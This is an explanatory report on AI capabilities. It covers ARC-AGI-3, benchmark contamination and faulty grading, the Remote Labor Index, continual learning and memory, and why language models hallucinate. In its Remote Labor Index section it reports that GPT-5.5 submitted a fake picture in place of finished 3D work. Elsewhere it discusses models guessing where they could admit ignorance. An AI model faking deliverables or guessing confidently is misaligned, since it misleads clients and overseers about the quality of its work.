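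ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this position is not necessarily moving the goalposts. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize had also cited the gap between people and models on the same games as proof that AGI had not arrived. That claim is consistent with its later position if learning such games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, since a system that learns them may still be unable to learn other things a person can.

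*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) gives a similar view. Marcus has long argued that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated because Astra kept track of the games in its own compact notation, recording objects, rules and planned moves. He thought it unclear how robust this ability was, and expected many problems on open-ended tasks whose results software cannot easily check. Tests built from real freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, are more relevant to that prediction than puzzle games.

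Other researchers disagreed about what "general" requires. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He separates breadth from skill, as *Levels of AGI* does. On that view, Astra's scores were impressive, but AGI had already arrived several years earlier. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the field, said that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

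Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer simple questions. ARC-AGI-3 scores do not take into account how much training data or computing power a system uses. Astra's near-perfect run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

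## How test scores differ from performance in real work

Near-perfect scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 do not guarantee good performance in paid work. A high score can overstate a model's general competence if the model saw the questions in training, the grading is faulty, the testers chose tasks because they are easy to grade, or the published figure reflects the model's best attempt instead of its typical one.

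### Leaked answers and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from August 2024 until early 2026. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to fix it. It passes if its code succeeds on hidden tests, some of which came with the human programmers' fix. OpenAI chose the 500 problems by having software engineers review 1,699 from an older benchmark and discard the unclear or unfair ones.

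In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

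In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that the problem description did not. One set of tests worked only if the repaired code contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

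Faults like these lower scores, while contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, raises them. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the human programmers' code.

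The two defects together made further gains hard to interpret. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. With the best score already at 81%, a model could improve much further only by passing unfair tests, which is easier if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it correctly recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

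OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, and the 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so the audit doesn't show that earlier progress on the benchmark wasn't real. But it does show that small differences between scores near 80% are weak evidence of differences in programming ability. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

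### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmark scores have risen faster than the economic effects of AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes part of this gap to the fact that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade. Further training also works best where answers are easy to check, according to *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by AISI, a British government institute. Such benchmarks therefore favour the models' strengths. Work that depends on taste, or on decisions whose results take years to appear, is harder to test and to train for.

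Epoch AI tried to avoid this bias by giving models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks. A report that earns 65% may still need a person to redo much of it. The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

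### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client would accept the finished work. It uses 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers, in fields including architecture, video games, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good or better. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

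In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many of the failures were basic. Across the agents tested, about 18% of submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisation.

The July 2026 scores below come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update by the benchmark's developers. The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

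| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The top score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. Fable 5.2 more than doubled the 17.9% scored by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but still failed on almost three projects in five. For forecasting the next few years, the speed of the rise matters more than the failures, since a model that fails most projects today may not do so for long. A business that wants to hand over work now without checking it has more reason to care about the failures.

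The rise in scores from October 2025 to July 2026 reflects changes to the harness and budgets as well as better models. For the July tests, the developers added a second agent to the harness to act as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

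This score, like other all-or-nothing scores, may make progress look more sudden than it was. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare pairs of agents' submissions and choose which was closer to success. Newer models generally did better than older ones in these comparisons, even though almost all of their projects failed.

Human judges are expensive, so the benchmark's developers tried AI judges instead. According to 新智元, these overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished work, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. Automatic grading can therefore inflate scores, not just lower them as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

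A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because the benchmark leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to judge. A specialist did each project, and few people could produce acceptable architectural drawings, animations and sound effects all by themselves. The score is therefore a better measure of how much of a varied workforce's output a system could replace than of whether the system is as capable as one person.

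### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Many employers need a system that gets simple things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, without tools.

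The results depend greatly on what counts as success. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, so its accuracy on a single try is 83%. If a tester picks four of the six attempts at random, at least one will be right, but the chance that all four are right is 33%. The strictest score in the study requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, so all 16 answers must be correct.

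| Measure | Best five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one correct answer in 16 attempts at a group | 100% |
| All 16 answers correct | 80% to 92%, average 86% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. The 100% figure is weak support for this, since a model needs only one correct answer to any of the four different questions in a group. The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and only 97.9% of the time when allowed four tries at the same question. Its few errors were mostly on particular questions that it got wrong repeatedly. With four tries at each of four questions, random errors would have left it with all 16 answers correct in only about 70% of the groups, but it achieved this in 92%. Still, models that failed one question usually succeeded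 on its close variants, so they did not lack the skill entirely.

The test's designers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. Four people tried each original question. On the questions that the designers kept, their accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. Nobody measured how often a person would answer all 16 correctly, so the 86% does not show that models are less consistent than people.

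People and the models make different kinds of mistakes. One AI judge classified 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second put the share at 72%. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. On the larger set of questions that people tried, people did best on visual questions and worst on arithmetic and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse order. More reasoning did little to improve the models' visual perception. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only three on visual ones.

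Another 8% of wrong answers resembled a mild form of contamination. In these, the model gave the usual answer to a well-known riddle even though the question had changed a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. The designers had written new questions, so the models could not have memorised the answers, but familiarity with similar questions still misled them.

### An uneven profile

Even within one field, success varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents performed in the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the following estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help.

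| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates for different types of work ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between shorter and longer tasks in October, so the type of work appears to matter more than its length, at least over this range. The figures come from one company whose staff know the agents well. If researchers mostly hand over tasks they expect an agent to finish, the success rate on all their work would be lower.

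In November 2026, researchers working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and contrast such achievements with AI's failures at tasks that people consider routine. Most of the experts AISI had interviewed earlier considered a lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming of AI systems, a view that is now out of date, at least in mathematics.

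Reliable checking helps explain how both results are possible. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and proof-checking software can discard the failures. So in mathematics, the best attempt is often the one that matters. A person who asks a model to count the items on a shelf usually has no such checker and would have to count them to know whether the answer was right.

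"Narrow" no longer describes systems with this profile well. The word suits a chess program or AlphaFold, each of which can do only one kind of task. Claude Fable 5.2 can write software, answer questions about pictures and complete freelance projects in several trades, though its reliability varies across tasks. It had the highest score in Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, but came ninth out of 18 on the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, with 74%.

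One could still argue that such a model is a large bundle of narrow skills, each learned from similar tasks. The high scores in areas where answers are easy to check fit that view. The freelance results count against it to some extent, because the projects are varied, their descriptions can't be found online, and the benchmark's developers keep 230 of the 240 private. But a company could have trained its model on similar commissions. Mazeika and colleagues suggest a more demanding standard, the ability to take on new kinds of job as they arise. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people moved to, whereas a system with general skills could.

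## Persistent memory and learning after training

People improve at a new kind of job over weeks, partly by remembering corrections. Current language models do this poorly. A model's parameters, or weights, normally stop changing when the developer releases it, which is largely why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers have added other kinds of memory, but researchers disagree about whether these can replace learning.

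### Four kinds of memory

Suppose that in January a user tells her assistant to send project updates to her team by chat instead of email. In March she asks it to tell the team that a launch is delayed. It should use chat without a reminder.

The assistant's weights store what it learned in training, including how to write a clear message and operate a chat program. They contain nothing about this team, and Monday's correction does not change them. The developer could train a later model on the conversation, but that would be a slow and expensive way to teach it one preference.

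The context window holds the correction while the conversation continues and there is room. A new conversation in March starts without it. Keeping a single conversation going for months would take a lot of computation, because the work needed for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*). Compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, saves space but may drop a passing remark about chat.

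External notes can last longer. The software saves text outside the model and later copies parts of it into the context window. *LEDGER* (2026) describes several systems of this kind. In MemGPT, the model moves text in and out of storage and edits its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts from each session, and the model adds, updates or deletes entries. For notes to work in March, the assistant has to save the correction, realise that it should search for it, find it and apply it. The second step is easy to miss, because a request to "let the team know" gives no hint that a stored preference exists. *DolphinBench* (2026) therefore tests memory by giving agents tasks, since a direct question about which platform a team uses would reveal that there is something to look up.

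The fourth kind of memory is a lasting change to the weights. If further training built the correction into the weights, the model would use chat in March without looking anything up, and it might also handle related requests better. But training on the correction could damage something else.

### How new learning erases old learning

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights can show how it happens. The model multiplies its first input by the first weight and its second input by the second weight, then adds the results.

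1. Both weights are 1, so the model correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1).
2. A new example requires the answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0), but the model answers 1.
3. Training adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. The second input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and it rises to 3.
4. The model now gets the new example right, but it answers 4 for the inputs (1, 1).

The training in step 3 left out the old example, so nothing kept its answer correct. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, and training on the two examples together would produce them. But if a third example required the answer 1 for the inputs (0, 1), no pair of weights would fit all three. A model can forget because its new training leaves out old examples, or because no setting of its weights fits every example.

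Language models have far more weights, but many skills depend on the same ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89%.

Developers already face this problem because they train models in several rounds. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that each round can erode what a model learned in earlier ones. It cites evidence that training on a series of new tasks weakened the effects of models' safety training as well as their general abilities. An assistant that learned continually from its users would go through many more rounds, without a developer testing it after each one.

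### Replaying old material

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 2 million parameters four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned new ones. They then had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks and trained it on these alongside each new task, which eliminated the forgetting without any stored data.

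Marek and colleagues used a similar method to teach Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They had the model generate ordinary text and penalised any change in its predictions on that text. The model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

Replay could not help a model that had no spare capacity. The team trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. When they then trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, while a model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved without that loss. Developers who train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run may therefore also be making it harder to train them on new material later.

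Lin and colleagues also object that a model with more experience has more to rehearse. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that models forgot most when the new material was very different from their original training data, and that rehearsal, by mixing in old data, helped most in those cases.

### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added modules. The modules still influence the model's answers on every subject, so they can interfere with old knowledge. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, LoRA reduced the drop on NaturalQuestions only from 89% to 71%. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million parameters, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

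Lin and colleagues did much better with a model that contained a memory layer, a table of a million slots of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, they updated just 500 slots, choosing those that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. The model learned as many new facts as it did with the other methods, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later added such layers to already pretrained models and again found little forgetting. A thousand facts is still little experience compared with years of work.

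### Using the prompt as a teacher

A model can often follow a correction in its prompt before its weights have been trained on it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this ability to train the weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question and an expert's example answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. If this method were applied to the assistant, the teacher would have Monday's correction in its prompt, and the student would learn to behave the same way without it.

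With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to use software tools, answer science questions and reason about medical cases, one skill after another, and kept the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill when training moved on to the next. The team also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, after its original training data ended. They tested it with direct questions about the facts and with questions that relied on them indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

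| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

On these questions, looking up the facts worked at least as well as learning them. But the researchers supplied the right article every time, and a real search system will sometimes fail to find it.

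Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On the science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion parameters and seven points better at 14 billion. It learns from expert examples, whereas an assistant mostly has unsorted conversations to learn from.

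Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, and several studies had found that it causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that it still caused catastrophic forgetting when models learned a series of visual reasoning tasks.

### Updating weights while reading

Tandon and colleagues built models that keep training as they read. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, the model adjusts some of its weights to predict that block better. It can directly access only about the last 8,000 tokens, so it depends on the changed weights for anything earlier. The original training optimizes the starting weights so that these quick adjustments work well. To protect existing knowledge, the team limited the adjustments to the last quarter of the model's layers and put a fixed component beside each part that changes.

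With 3 billion parameters, the model benefited from longer texts as much as an ordinary transformer that could look back over everything, up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it was 2.7 times faster. But it loses detail because the weights hold a compressed version of the text, so a single remark about chat might not be kept. The adjustments to the weights also start over with each text. For Monday's correction to last until March, the software would have to keep the changed weights for that user, and forgetting would then become a concern again.

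### Keeping the ability to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a simple linear model.

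The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The algorithm tracks how strongly each unit influences the next layer and occasionally resets one of the least influential. The reset unit gets new random input weights, while its output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. It is then exempt from further resets for a while so that it has time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm reset a unit in the network's final 512-unit layer about once every 200 training steps.

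That experiment introduced 100 image categories, five at a time. By the end, a standard network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed the gap.

According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The 2024 paper does not establish this larger claim. It treats the loss of learning ability as a separate problem from forgetting. In the experiment with pairs of categories, the team tested the networks only on the current pair. In the experiment with 100 categories, the networks kept training on the old categories as new ones were added, so they had little chance to forget them. The team did not test language models.

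### When notes go out of date

Notes don't change the model's weights, so they avoid catastrophic forgetting, but they can go out of date. If the team moves to a different chat program in February, a search in March will probably still find the old note because it is about the right subject, and the assistant will post the message in the old program, where nobody will read it.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether outdated notes can be worse than none. In one simulation, an agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and partway through, the right choices were reversed without warning. In another, a user's preferences changed. The table shows how often each kind of agent succeeded after a full reversal.

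| Test | Keeps every note active | No memory | Withdraws contradicted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools | 21% | 31% | 95% |
| User preferences | 14% | 84% | 87% |

Keeping every note does more harm than good if the errors caused by outdated notes outweigh the benefit from notes that are still correct. For example, if the system retrieves an outdated note in 80% of tasks and the agent follows it in half of those, outdated notes cause errors in 40% of tasks.

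These two simulations used fixed programs in place of a language model, so the 21% and 31% show what happens when an agent trusts its notes, not how often a real assistant would trust them. Withdrawing contradicted notes helped much less in the preference test than in the tool test. Over the whole preference test, the agent that withdrew them was not reliably better than one with no memory.

Replacing an old note with the latest one is sometimes enough. When Zhou and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about facts that later statements had updated, replacement raised accuracy from 58% to 89%, matching their own method. But in the tool test, replacement did no better than keeping everything, because the agent saved only actions that worked and rarely found a new one to save while it followed the old note. On questions that required combining several facts, even the team's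 own method was right only 4% of the time.

Other work with language models supports this. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters gave an outdated answer 61% to 66% of the time, whether it had the full history in its context window or relied on one of three systems for storing and searching it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that agents never removed wrong claims from their notes, but only added corrections further down. The agents could work around the contradictions because a complete log of each game showed which claim was right, but an assistant has no such log of a team's habits.

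*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found that they concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting it, deleting it or undoing its effects, though the survey does not claim to cover the whole field. *Harness the Memory* (2026) compared four benchmarks and found that each covers only part of what a long-running agent does with its memory. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) warns that low scores on "selective forgetting" may come from the questions or the scoring rule rather than a missing ability.

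### Whether experience improves later work

Remembering a correction is only part of learning a job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get better with practice in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, and earns a higher score for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

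To separate learning from existing skill, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The gain is the improvement from experience as a percentage of the largest improvement possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15 out of 60, or 25%.

| Model | Gain with the full history in context | Gain with the model's own notes |
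|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems, which was true of most but not all of the systems they tried. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with the memory system Mem0, as much as with the full history, and the margins of error were wide. Among commercial products, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which compacts long conversations automatically, gained 23.9%. Many systems kept early mistaken assumptions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The models date from early 2026, each task had only tens of problems, and the study tested no method that changes the weights.

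Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) made that comparison in *Continual-ARC*. They gave models 200 grid puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came back after a gap with a new grid, so models could benefit from remembering the rule but not the old answer. Models lost points for wrong answers and for requesting examples. Afterwards the researchers froze each system and measured how many fewer points it lost than when starting from nothing, both on the 25 familiar rules and on 100 new ones. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model.

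| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changed weights | 57% | 29% |

Only changing the weights clearly helped with new rules. Qwen could not apply the notes to rules it had not seen, even when they were written by GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had solved 98% of the puzzles.

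The software caused part of the failure. When GLM kept its own notes, it wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle and selected them before it had any information about which task was coming. GLM saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM exactly how to store, check and reuse a program for each rule, its saving on familiar rules rose to 74%. Notes can therefore work well for remembering if someone has designed the right way to keep them.

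The advantage of changing the weights also has caveats. Qwen learned by imitating GLM, which had expert instructions that Qwen never saw, and part of what it learned was how to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it had learned more than how to use the harness. But the team's attempts to train the weights without a stronger teacher failed, and a leading model has no stronger model to imitate.

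### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

Hendrycks and colleagues regard the lack of lasting learning as perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers it a main one. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, written with Hendrycks's input, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary engineering can probably close every gap in the AGI score except continual learning, which they expect to require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

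Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of human data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects smaller changes to be enough. Khoja and Hiscott quote him saying in August 2025 that "models learn within the context". He suggested that developers could train models specifically to do this better, or even update the weights during a conversation, and described these ideas as very close to existing ones. He and Hendrycks therefore disagree more about how hard it will be to make weight updates work than about whether they may be needed.

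Amodei's view has some support. Keeping the full history gave the largest gain in Asawa and colleagues' tests, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it retained its earlier reasoning. But a game or a few dozen problems is much shorter than a job, and the best gain was only a quarter of what was possible. The results on new puzzle rules support Hendrycks and Patel's view, though they come from small models, and a leading model might write more general notes and use them better.

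A more decisive experiment would test three versions of one leading model on several months of real work. One would keep as much history as possible in its context window, another would keep notes, and the third would update its weights. All three would need the same feedback and budget. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), such a test should measure whether improvements last, whether the agent can revise them when the world changes, and whether they carry over to tasks it has not seen. The researchers would also have to check that the third version kept its old skills and safety training.

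If the versions with fixed weights improved on unfamiliar work as much as the third version, long contexts and notes would be an adequate substitute for learning. If they improved only at repeating what they had already done, while the third version kept improving on unfamiliar work, Hendrycks and Patel would be right about the obstacle. If the third version improved only when it had a stronger model to imitate, the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott expect would still be missing.

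## Factual reliability

Better memory alone would not make a model's statements true. In the AGI score, GPT-5 earned no points for avoiding hallucinations, and AISI warns that hallucinations make people less willing to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Wrong answers have several causes, which need different remedies.

### Gaps, overconfidence and lapses

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for the date of an obscure ruling that its training text never mentioned. The assistant has a gap in its knowledge, which more training data or a web search could fill. If it makes up a date instead of saying that it doesn't know, it is also overconfident. A developer could fix the overconfidence without teaching the assistant any new facts. Later the lawyer asks the assistant to add up some fees, which it nearly always does correctly, but this time it gets the total wrong. The natural remedy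 for a lapse like this is to check the work.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 75% of the answers it rates as 75% certain. A model with low accuracy can still be well calibrated if its confidence is equally low.

Unlike *Humanity's First Exam*, most tests ask each question only once, so they miss lapses. A model's answer may also depend on whether a question is asked alone or with others. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduced a test that asks five factual questions separately and then together in one long query, to see whether the answers stay the same.

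### Why a well-trained model makes up facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it work out a new one.

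Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, to estimate how often the next statement from the same source would be about someone new. A model that imitates the source closely will therefore also give birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time. It can only guess these dates, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong. The model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear in the training text many times.

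The general proof turns the language model into a judge of statements. Half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the judge accepts those to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

V/E, the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, is small for facts such as birthdays. δ, which measures one kind of miscalibration, tends to be small after pretraining. If the judge can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it is wrong about half the time, so nearly all the birthdays the model states are false.

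The 20% in the example is approximate because the exact theorem subtracts further terms, which shrink as the training data grows. For a calibrated model trained on a billion such facts, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%, but with a million facts it is about 8%.

This theory allows for finished products that don't hallucinate. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is poorly calibrated in the theory's sense because it doesn't imitate its training text, but later stages of training can move a model toward this behavior.

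The theory also doesn't explain some errors, which have other causes. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The model DeepSeek-V3, which receives text as tokens instead of letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

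*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, presented an earlier version of the theory that used a narrower idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" there is anything the source of the training text contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

### Why grading rewards guessing

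Developers could train models to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". When answers are graded only as right or wrong, any answer with some chance of being correct has a higher expected score than no answer. A developer who picks the model version with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

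They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Ordinary grading would give it an expected 0.6 points for the same guess. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

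Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Stating the penalty in the question itself is new, and it lets a single model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are serious. In everyday use, however, few people tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each has a single answer that should not change over time. The question writers kept only questions that OpenAI's models had got wrong in at least one of four responses, so models make mistakes on SimpleQA more often than they do in general.

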